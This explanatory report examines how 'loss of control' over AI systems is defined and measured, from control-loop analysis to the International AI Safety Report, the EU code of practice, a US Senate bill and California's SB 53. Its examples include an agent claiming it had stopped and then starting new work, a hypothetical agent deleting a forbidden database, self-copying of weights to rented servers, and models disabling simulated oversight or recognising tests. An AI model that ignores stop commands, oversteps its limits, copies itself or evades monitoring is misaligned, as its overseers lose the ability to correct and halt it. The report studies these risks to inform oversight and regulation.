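# Loss of control over AI systems: operational definitions and indicators

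## What control of an AI system means

People lose control over an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Regulators in California and the European Union now expect the developers of the most capable models to assess this risk, and researchers run tests meant to show how close it is. Both groups need some idea of what control consists of, which a small, harmless failure can illustrate.

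*Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (ConnectOnion, 2026) describes a test in which an operator allowed an AI agent to run a command that only waits for two minutes, and then pressed Stop. The chat window promptly showed the command as interrupted, but the computer's process list showed it still running, along with the shell that had launched it. ConnectOnion, which makes software for building agents, traced the fault to its own code, which had stopped waiting for the command's result without ending the command. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported much the same fault in a September 2025 version and gave steps for reproducing it, under the heading *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*. In a later post in the thread, a user complains of having to kill leftover processes by hand after every cancelled command. Neither fault did serious damage, and two reports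 are too few to show how common such faults are.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It is built around a language model, which only writes text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the program around the model a *harness*. The harness passes the task to the model, turns the model's text into actions such as opening a file or running a command, reports the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. So when a model "sends an email", it writes a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, concludes that people can halt an agent at this point by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces. But a harness has bugs, like any other software. Joshi built one and scored it against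 a checklist of 30 items, and it failed 14, including the item on "a stop that is true everywhere".

### The control loop

Safety engineers have a standard way to model control, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which they developed for industries where accidents kill people. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method based on it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies both to AI. In its scheme, a *controller* receives information about a *controlled process* through a *sensor*, interprets it using a model of how the process works, chooses a command, and sends it through an *actuator*. The controller may be a person, a team, a computer program or another AI agent (Mylius, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025). The loop is meant to keep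 the process within stated safety limits, and control is lost when the loop no longer does so.

In the ConnectOnion test, the operator was the controller, the Stop button and the harness were the actuator, and the chat window was the sensor. Under the definition in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a controlled process can also be a controller. The operator controlled the agent, which controlled the shell command, so there were two loops, one above the other. Pressing Stop broke the lower loop, and the command kept running without a controller. The operator saw nothing in the chat window that gave a reason to look further.

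Every step of the loop can go wrong in its own way.

People observe an AI system through feedback, which can be false, late or missing. In a Cursor bug report titled *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, an agent wrote that it had stopped and was waiting for instructions, then immediately began a new task. Late feedback is harder to notice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a coding agent at a generic AI company. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it has ended. A warning may therefore arrive after a reviewer has accepted the agent's code.

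Control can fail when the person in charge has to decide whether to intervene. They may misunderstand the system, for instance because an update has changed its abilities. They may also understand it correctly and still do nothing. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know they should take a system offline but hold back because revenue or a critical service depends on it. Perez cites a similar failure in aviation, where pilots were found to abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. The person present may also lack the authority to intervene. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, a connected oven managed by an agent overheats, and the only person at home is a child with no account.

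*Commanding.* STPA sorts unsafe commands into four kinds: a command that is never given, an unneeded command that does harm, a command given at the wrong time, and a command that lasts too long or ends too soon. Carlucci and colleagues describe a case of bad timing, in which a company's safety staff shut down an agent after it has already produced dangerous output. The staff identified the danger correctly, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown took too long. A command can also come from the wrong person. Perez describes a stranger who used the same display name as an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The owner lost control of the agent because it obeyed the stranger's commands.

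Stopping an agent may not stop everything it has started. By the time someone presses Stop, the agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or changed settings that other programs read. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent triggers the task. The operator has to disable the task first, which requires a reliable record of everything the agent has started. If the agent has already sent information outside the organisation or altered another organisation's computers, stopping it does not reverse that.

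All of this has to happen in time, and the time available depends on the process. Carlucci and colleagues define control inside an AI company as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. A stop that takes ten minutes may be fast enough for an agent tidying a photo archive, but it is too slow for one selling off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

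None of these failures requires the AI to intend anything. Barrett and colleagues add that a loop can end in a loss even when every component works properly. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this might happen over months. Staff grant exceptions to the rules on what the agent may do and delete alerts that have never caught anything. The agent writes more code, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change is sensible by itself, but they all loosen control because they all respond to the same pressure to get work done. This account is plausible but so far unconfirmed, because only the companies hold the records needed to check it.

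The method behind that story also assumes that nothing in the system is working against the controls, but a capable agent might be. Perez compares such an agent with a train, which resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas the agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and find a way around it. It could feed false information to the sensor or dispute the identity of whoever gives the order. The loop still shows where to look for such problems. However, Barrett and colleagues examined only its simplest form, in which people supervise one system in operation, and they leave open whether the scheme would work for an AI far more capable than its supervisors.

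### Weights, capability and propensity

The model inside an agent consists of *weights*, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. "Stopping the system" can therefore mean either ending one running agent or making sure that no copy runs anywhere. A developer can enforce the second only on machines it controls. For this reason, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to copy one's own weights to an outside server among the properties relevant to loss of control.

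A system's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, and its *propensity* is how often it does something without being asked. To measure capability, a tester tells the model to do a task and gives it as much help as possible. To measure propensity, the tester sets a different task and watches whether the behaviour appears. One model may be able to copy itself but never do so, while another keeps trying and fails. Neither has escaped, but the first needs monitoring for changes in behaviour and the second for growth in skill. Uuk and colleagues focused mostly on capabilities, partly because they found little research on propensities, and they concede that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish.

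### Alignment and control

People have control of an AI system if they can direct, correct and stop it, whatever objectives it pursues. This differs from alignment: a system is *aligned* to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A misaligned agent may still be fully under control if it runs in a sealed environment, has no network access and cannot change its own permissions. Uuk and colleagues accept this but warn that researchers dispute whether any safety measures would be enough for a highly capable system.

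They also hold that a system perfectly aligned to its developers will remain controllable. That is reasonable under their definition, where control means that developers can predict and steer the AI's behaviour, but it is too strong once control includes the rest of the loop. The leftover command in the ConnectOnion test had no objectives, and a perfectly aligned agent would still have left it running. Barrett and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an AI shares its operators' aims, concludes that a particular command would put the system in a dangerous state, and does not carry it out. Even if the AI is right, its operators have lost the ability to command it.

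Whether a model is under control also depends on who is supposed to control it. A model that follows its developer's intentions may refuse a customer's instruction, and the developer and customer will then disagree about whether it is under control.

### Terms that observation can settle

An *operational definition* says what observation would show that a term applies. "The agent has stopped" is too vague to be one because it doesn't say what to check. After finding its fault, ConnectOnion wrote a test that starts a real process, records its identification number, sends the Stop signal and passes only if no process with that number remains. Lu requires more. There must be no running processes, no pending tasks and no remaining access permissions, as checked by a verifier whose criteria and records the agent cannot alter. Lu cautions that even then, a pass confirms only the conditions checked.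 An operational definition of loss of control would need to be as specific but broader, stating whose control is at issue, over what, which commands must succeed and how quickly, and who verifies the result.

An *indicator* is something observable that people take as a sign that loss of control is nearer or has begun. Many indicators are results from testing a model, but others describe how people oversee it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, how much agent-written code each reviewer has to check, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. Barrett and colleagues propose that audits look for such "weak signals" before an incident, arguing that organisations grow complacent while nothing goes wrong.

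An indicator's usefulness depends on how well it represents what it stands for. Uuk and colleagues assessed this in 19 studies by asking whether each test measured the property it named, covered the whole of that property, and gave a result that would hold outside the test. No study scored high on the last criterion, *external validity*. Their sample ends with models from mid-2025, so newer experiments may do better.

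Indicators also differ in the kind of event they record. If testers instruct a model to copy its own weights on a practice network and it succeeds, they have seen a *precursor*, an ability that a loss of control might draw on. If the model starts such a transfer during ordinary work, without being instructed to, and a firewall blocks it, that is an *attempt*. If a copy is running on a machine that the developer cannot reach, that is an *outcome*. A precursor is evidence about capability, an attempt is evidence about propensity, and an outcome also shows that the safeguards failed. These events need not occur in that order, and one can occur without the others. For example, the command that kept running after the Stop button was pressed was a very small-scale outcome that no person or system had attempted.

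People who use "loss of control" without saying which of these they mean will misread the evidence, counting either too many incidents or too few. Carlucci and colleagues found researchers applying the term both to a permanent, irrecoverable loss of oversight and to temporary departures from intended behaviour. They found no operationally complete definition in either California's statute or the European code of practice. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path back, while others distinguish degrees. The Cursor bug is a loss of control on the loosest usage, and an authority that collected every such case would struggle to pick out the one that mattered. The strictest usage excludes anything that can still be repaired, so a blocked attempt at self-copying would be recorded as a software fault.

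Perez, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, argues that a more capable system may try to evade control only when its supervisors would not detect the attempt. If so, a drop in recorded attempts could mean either that the danger has fallen or that people have become worse at detecting it.

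## The International AI Safety Report's definition

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a joint scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, became its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), brought together 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The British government helped run the secretariat but left the content to the scientists, who summarised existing research and recommended no policies.

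In its chapter on risks, the International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path" to regaining it. Control here means being able to oversee a system and adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The report, published in January 2025, calls these scenarios hypothetical and does not specify what observation would show that one had occurred.

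### What would settle each condition

A general-purpose system can perform a wide variety of tasks. Suppose an agent writes a computer worm that keeps spreading after the agent's owner has shut the agent down. Nobody controls the worm, but it can do only what it was programmed to do, so it is not general-purpose and this is not loss of control as Bengio defines it. If the worm also carries the agent's weights and runs the model on each machine it reaches, it is a general-purpose system. Investigators can tell the two apart by examining an infected machine, because the weights of a capable model take up a lot of disk space and need powerful hardware to run. The definition covers "one or more" systems, so investigators who stop the copy they examined still have to find out whether others are running.

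It is harder to establish that a system is outside *anyone's* control. A thief who copies a developer's model and uses it for fraud has taken it out of the developer's control, but the thief can still direct and stop it. The International AI Safety Report treats such cases separately, as malicious use. Finding one person who can see what the system is doing, order it to stop and confirm that it has stopped is enough to show that the condition is not met. To show that it is met, investigators would have to rule out the developer, the customer, the hosting company and anyone else who might have a password. In practice, they would ask the people most likely to have control to try to stop the system, and after enough failures conclude that nobody can.

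The definition also leaves open whether an unused power to halt an AI system counts as control. A cloud company can switch off any machine it rents out, but it usually doesn't know what its customers are running, so it isn't overseeing the systems it could halt.

"No clear path" is the vaguest part. A path is a series of steps that people could take to regain control, and it can reasonably be called clear if they can say beforehand which machines to switch off, who has authority over each one, and in what order to act. A written plan would be evidence of a path, and a rehearsed plan would be better evidence. Regaining control would prove that a path existed, but only after the fact. The only evidence against a path is that nobody has found one so far. The International AI Safety Report also sets no time limit, so a plan that takes a year could count as a clear path even if the system can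 do its damage in a day. Nor does the report set a budget or specify who has to be able to see the path.

### A copied model in two places

An invented example shows where the phrase begins to apply. A developer discovers that an agent has copied its own weights to a server it rented from a hosting company, and that the copy is running. The developer finds the server's address in its network records and telephones the host, which switches the machine off and finds from its own records that the copy sent nothing to any other machine. For six hours nobody had directed or observed the copy, so it was arguably outside anyone's control. But the definition does not apply, because the developer could regain control with one telephone call. If the host had refused to help, a court could have ordered it to, and the path to regaining control would have been slower but still clear.

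Now suppose the copy had sent the weights elsewhere before the host acted. More copies are running on machines it rented under false names or broke into, and each copy can start others. The developer can trace a few of the copies from the first server's records, but not the rest.

"No clear path" starts to apply when the people responding can no longer identify every machine running a copy and someone able to switch it off. This matters more than the number of copies. If ten thousand copies are running in one company's data centre, there is still a clear path because the company can switch them all off, but there is no clear path if three copies are running on machines that nobody can locate.

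The responders may still win if they shut down copies faster than the surviving copies replace them. Suppose they shut down a fraction *p* of the running copies each day, and each surviving copy then starts *r* new ones on average. The number of copies changes by a factor of (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) a day, so it falls only if *p* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). For example, if every four surviving copies start one new copy a day, *r* is 0.25, and the responders have to shut down more than 20% of the running copies each day.

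The responders do not know how many copies there are. If they shut down 100 today, that could be 30% of about 333 copies, in which case the total will shrink by an eighth each day, or 10% of 1,000, in which case it will grow by an eighth each day. At the same rates, a week later they would be shutting down about 39 copies a day in the first case and about 228 in the second. Only then could they begin to tell whether they had been on a path to regaining control on the first day. Even then, a fall in daily shutdowns could mean that they had found the badly hidden copies first and were missing the others.

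An authority that must decide on the first day whether it has lost control is therefore making a forecast. If responders later succeed, that proves a path to regaining control existed, but not that anyone could have seen it at the time. They may also still find a path after a year without success.

The definition sets no threshold of harm, so a loss of control need not be catastrophic. Bengio points out that computer viruses have long been able to spread in large numbers, and almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. The definition includes a copy that performs only harmless tasks on unknown machines, but excludes a system that does enormous damage before its owner switches it off.

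### Active and passive loss

The copied model is a case of *active* loss of control, in which a system works against oversight. In *passive* loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop exercising meaningful oversight. They may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

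The writing group connects passive loss with research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without questioning it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe newer evidence in the report's second edition. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people doing an AI-assisted annotation task were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a clinical study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it for diagnosis. These results make it plausible that oversight weakens with use, but they concern individuals doing single tasks, and the clinicians could still have switched the software off.

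That is also why passive loss fits the definition awkwardly. A system that somebody is able to halt is still under someone's control, even if that person never halts it. Passive loss therefore counts only if this ability has decayed, for example because the staff who could do the work without the system have left, or because nobody understands its decisions well enough to recognise a bad one. An organisation could test for this by running without the system for a day and seeing what fails.

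Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the passive route from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. For example, a government needs citizens who work and pay taxes, so it has a reason to listen to them. If AI replaces most human work, a government could draw its revenue from automated firms and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would have less effect. Losing influence in one area would also speed up its loss in others, because those with economic power influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence without a sudden takeover.

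If this happened, there would be no clear path back, because people would need the help of institutions that no longer depended on them. The argument assumes that AI will replace human work almost entirely, and that laws and constitutions will not keep institutions responsive once they have no economic reason to be. Both assumptions are open to dispute. An indicator is also hard to find. Workers' share of national income should fall, but Bengio reports that it already fell by about six percentage points worldwide between 1980 and 2022, mostly before general-purpose AI existed. A further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

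Researchers have studied passive loss far less than active loss. The International AI Safety Report lists this among the main gaps in the evidence, and most of its section on loss of control deals with systems that actively undermine control.

### Having the capability and using it

In the 2025 edition, active loss of control has two main requirements. An AI system must have capabilities that would let it undermine human control, and it must use them to do so. The edition lists ten *control-undermining capabilities* proposed by researchers, many of them at AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cut the list to seven in 2026.

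| Capability | What the system can do | On the 2026 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Make and carry out plans on its own, delegate tasks and use many tools | Yes |
| Deception | Systematically produce false beliefs in others | Yes |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach a goal that involve evading oversight | As "oversight evasion" |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Yes |
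| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running | Yes |
| Persuasion | Convince people to do or believe something | Yes |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself in changing circumstances | Yes |
| AI development | Modify itself or build AI systems with greater capabilities | No |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons | No |
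| General R&D | Do research and develop technology in many fields | No |

Both editions define the capabilities purely by what a system does, without assuming it is conscious or thinks like a person. Researchers can therefore test for each capability, but they cannot just add up the results, because Bengio reports no agreement on which combination, at what level, would be enough. Some capabilities can also produce others. For example, a system that is good at AI development might build a successor with the rest. The 2026 list is explicitly incomplete. It omits offensive cyber capabilities and automated AI research, but these are still a concern and both come up elsewhere in the same section.

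The level of skill required also depends on the defences. A model with a company's administrator password would need far less skill than a closely confined one. Better oversight raises the minimum, and AI may help people improve that oversight.

A system that has these capabilities might use them against its overseers because somebody tells it to. One person with access could instruct it to resist all interference and ignore any later requests, including that person's own, after which nobody would control it. Someone might do this out of malice, or because they believe, as some AI researchers do, that humanity ought to hand over control to superior systems. The International AI Safety Report found little evidence on how many people would try this, and little work on safeguards against them.

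The more common worry is that a system will do so without being instructed to, because it is misaligned. The International AI Safety Report describes two ways this can happen.

In *goal misspecification*, developers reward something other than what they want. In one experiment, people rated an AI system's summaries but did not have time to check everything, so the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system draws the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin, which at first was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. The International AI Safety Report found little evidence that misgeneralisation is a major problem in general-purpose systems so far.

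Some misalignment would be hard to detect. A dog scolded for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off only while its owner is at home. Similarly, a system that can tell when people are watching it could learn to behave well only then. Bengio calls this *deceptive alignment* and notes that researchers had studied it mainly in artificial settings.

There is also a mathematical argument that a misaligned system would try to escape control. Most goals are harder to achieve reliably if an overseer might interfere. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to make itself difficult to switch off. The same is true for a very wide range of other goals. In some mathematical models, most of the ways a capable system could generalise from its training lead it to seek power or avoid oversight.

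It is less certain how far this applies to real systems. Some of the most important models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising is equally likely, whereas developers train systems to make some outcomes more likely than others. The models also rely on the concept of a system's goals, which nobody can observe directly in general-purpose AI. The argument gives a good reason to fear a very capable system with the wrong goals, but developers cannot use it to estimate how often their training will produce one.

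Experiments had not settled this by January 2025 either. There was some evidence that more capable systems are better at finding loopholes in the feedback people give them, but training with human feedback had greatly reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive output.

### How likely, and how soon

Experts disagreed widely about the likelihood of active loss of control in the next several years. Some considered it implausible, and some considered it likely. Others thought the likelihood modest but wanted to take it seriously because the consequences could be severe, which some experts believe could include human extinction. The International AI Safety Report gives no probabilities and does not report how many experts hold each view.

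Bengio does report a consensus that the systems that existed at the time could not undermine human control and that their capabilities were too weak to create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. Tests had found only rudimentary versions of some of the capabilities on the list. The forecast is that systems probably won't gain sufficient capabilities within several years unless AI progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule it out.

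The judgement was already becoming outdated before the report was published. The group finished writing on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that such progress could affect several risks, including loss of control, but that there was no public information yet about how o3 performed in the real world.

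Other researchers soon took up the definition. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the Safety Report's wording almost unchanged, but replaces "anyone's control" with "human control". It includes both active and passive loss of control, and repeats the Safety Report's finding that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed to cause it. In response to the disagreement among experts, it suggests that researchers try to estimate how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed. One such method is to have weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones.

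### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), defines loss of control differently, as scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm. The 2025 report changes "society" to "anyone", which matters for stolen models. If criminals run a stolen agent somewhere no police force can reach, society cannot constrain it, but the criminals can. This could be loss of control under the 2024 wording, but it is not under the 2025 wording.

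The older definition was easier to apply in one respect. It describes a situation in which people know that an agent is doing harm and would naturally try to stop it. If they tried and failed, that would show the definition was met. The 2025 definition doesn't require a situation that would prompt such an attempt, so a system could meet it for months without anyone trying to stop it.

The interim report also found broad agreement that the systems known in May 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control. It described the middle group of experts as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, which the 2025 edition changed to "modest-likelihood". The 2025 edition does not explain the change, and one changed word is not enough to show that expert opinion had shifted.

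After the January 2025 edition, the group issued shorter updates, including one in November 2025 on technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The second full edition, published in February 2026, revised both the definition and the judgement about existing systems.

The 2026 definition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The test is now the cost of regaining control rather than whether people can see a way to do it, so some cases are classified differently. If a model has spread through a hospital group's network and can only be removed by wiping every computer, the path to regaining control is clear and the 2025 definition does not apply, but the cost may be high enough to meet the 2026 one. A copy on an office computer that nobody has thought to check would meet the 2025 definition,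 because nobody can see a path, but not the 2026 one, because removing the copy would cost little once someone looked. Costs are easier to estimate in advance than clarity is, although Bengio and colleagues do not say how much is "extremely costly", or for whom. "Impossible" has the same weakness as "no clear path", since people can only report that they have not regained control yet.

Passive loss, which had its own paragraph and a place in a diagram in 2025, is now in a footnote that refers readers to a section on human autonomy. The report also adds a third requirement for active loss, beside capability and use, which is that people must deploy the system somewhere that gives it the opportunity to do harm. That opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. In the invented example, the agent could rent a server only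 because someone had given it internet access and a means of payment. This requirement is the easiest of the three to observe, because an operator can look up an agent's permissions in its settings, and can also change them quickly.

In 2025 the writing group found that AI systems were not capable of undermining control. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues saw "early signs" of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests, but they usually failed in basic ways or testers caught them. To escape control in the real world, a system would have to combine several capabilities over a long period, which systems at the time could not do. Bengio said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, just before the report's launch, that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

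Those findings depend on tests, and the same edition warns that tests have become less reliable. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, and some find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. A model that does poorly on a test of a dangerous capability may lack that capability, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until a model is in use. They also report that the length of task an agent can complete by itself had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a judgement based on agents' failure at long tasks needs regular checking.

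## Definitions used by regulators and policy bodies

A hypothetical case can be used to compare the official texts. A company uses an AI agent to work on its software and has told it in writing never to change the live database that holds customers' orders. The agent deletes the database anyway. Engineers notice at once, and within minutes they have revoked the agent's access and restored the data from a backup, with nobody hurt.

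Whether the company lost control depends on which text one applies. Some texts define loss of control by an ability that people lose, some by the system's behaviour, and some by the harm that follows. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, notes that the term appears in a California law, a U.S. Senate bill and a European code of practice, although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means. The definition also determines what evidence an investigator needs. Showing that people have lost an ability usually takes repeated tests, while misbehaviour can be shown with one instruction and one log file, and harm with evidence of injuries and repair bills.

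### Losing an ability

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale risks that come specifically from such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do this. The code is voluntary, but signatories must assess four named risks. One is loss of control, which the code defines as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The other three are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

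This definition does not require harm or permanence. Under the code, being hard to reverse can help make a risk systemic, but it is not essential. The code also lists possible causes of lost control, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, but does not require any particular one.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses similar wording. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's first brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct ...". The General Assembly set up the panel of 40 independent experts in August 2025, and the panel published the brief in September 2026 in response to that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

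The European Commission's code defines loss of control for a model, whereas the UN panel defines it for a system, which includes the harness (the software around the model) and its permissions. The same model may therefore be under control in one company's system but not in another's. The difference between the definitions is smaller in practice because developers following the code must consider the software that others may foreseeably build around their models.

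Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and one of the code's working groups, and he co-chairs the UN panel. Yet the Safety Report's definition is much stricter, covering only systems outside anyone's control. This suggests that the wording depends at least partly on each text's purpose, not only on disagreement among experts.

Both of the looser definitions are ambiguous in a way that matters for the database case. They could apply only when people have lost all three abilities, just as someone who "cannot read, write or speak Greek" can do none of the three. The database case would then fall outside them, because the engineers could still stop the agent. The definitions could also apply when people have lost any one of the abilities. This reading fits the purpose of the European code better, because a model that nobody can shut down is dangerous even if it usually follows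 instructions, and signatories are meant to interpret the code according to its purpose.

Even then, the answer depends on what "reliably" means. A single disobeyed instruction does not show how often the agent disobeys. The engineers could estimate this by repeating the task many times on a copy of the database. If the agent obeys 300 times in a row, they can be about 95% confident that it disobeys less than 1% of the time, because an agent that disobeys 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of obeying 300 times in a row. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work.

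Neither text specifies an acceptable failure rate. The European Commission leaves developers to set and justify their own levels of acceptable risk, but it gives more guidance on the quality of their tests. Testers should account for the possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming, and they should have enough time to do their work; 20 working days is suitable in most cases. Developers must normally also use independent evaluators. Under the European and UN definitions, the deleted database is therefore evidence of a loss of control, but isn't enough to establish it.

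The developer of the model would probably not have to report the deletion either. The code has a separate list of serious incidents that must be reported, most of which involve harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Deleting a database that is restored within minutes is unlikely to qualify. It might be a *near miss*, the code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Developers are to use near misses when identifying risks, but they may never hear of one that happens at a customer's company, so they are also asked to tell users how to report incidents.

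### Misbehaving

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system shows any of seven listed kinds of behaviour.

| What the AI system does | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Acts against its instructions or programming | The instruction and a log of the system's actions |
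| Departs from rules set by its designers or operators | The rule and the log |
| Changes operating rules or safety limits without permission | A history of the settings and of who approved each change |
| Works outside the scope people intended | A record of that scope, which may not exist |
| Pursues goals that people did not intend | Evidence of its goals, which nobody can observe directly |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | Records from the mechanism in question |
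| Is unpredictable in some other way that harms humanity | The harm, and grounds for calling the behaviour unpredictable |

The database case counts because the coding agent disobeyed an explicit instruction. It counts even though the engineers quickly regained control and the agent may have mistaken the production database for a test copy.

Read literally, the definition also covers a chatbot that writes 120 words after being told to stop at 100. A court might read it more narrowly, since the last item begins with "otherwise" and mentions harm to humanity, which could imply that the other six items also require harm. But those six don't mention harm, and requiring it would leave little reason to list them separately.

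The U.S. Senate bill uses a broader term, "adverse AI incident", which includes loss-of-control scenarios, attempts at deception by an AI system, and attempts to bring about any incident on its list. The agent's command would therefore have counted even if a permission setting had blocked the deletion.

The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to measure how likely such incidents are for each advanced system, but it would not require companies to report them. It defines an advanced system as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, and those that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A broad definition causes fewer problems here than it would in a reporting law, because testers can record many small failures and decide later which ones matter. The bill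 went to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed this as the latest action in June 2026.

### Causing harm

California enacted SB 53 on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. The law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses "loss of control" without defining the term, but it does define the harm that must follow.

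A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Senate bill.

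Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, of which there are four kinds:

- someone obtains, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

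The database case is none of these. Nobody was hurt, the model's weights were not involved, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A fall in the company's share price would not change this, because lost equity value doesn't count as property damage, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The agent did not deceive anyone either. Even if it had lied to the engineers, the deception clause would not have applied, because they worked for the customer, not the developer.

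That clause is the only one of the four that does not require actual harm. A developer would not have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it, but might have to report a model that deceives the developer during ordinary work or in a test of something else.

California's law can produce odd results. A developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that breaks one person's arm, but one that destroys $900 million of property and injures nobody falls below the threshold. Theft of the weights, whether by a person or by the model itself, is reportable in California only if it leads to death or injury. The European code treats self-exfiltration itself as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

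California developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state also receives some information before any harm occurs. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must normally send the office a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These assessments should cover models that get around oversight, but each developer sets its own thresholds. The law also provides for a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". AGORA's text does not include "critical safety incident" in that review, so the review may not show whether the reporting threshold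 is too high.

### Planning for an emergency

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The report addresses emergency services' need to know when to act.

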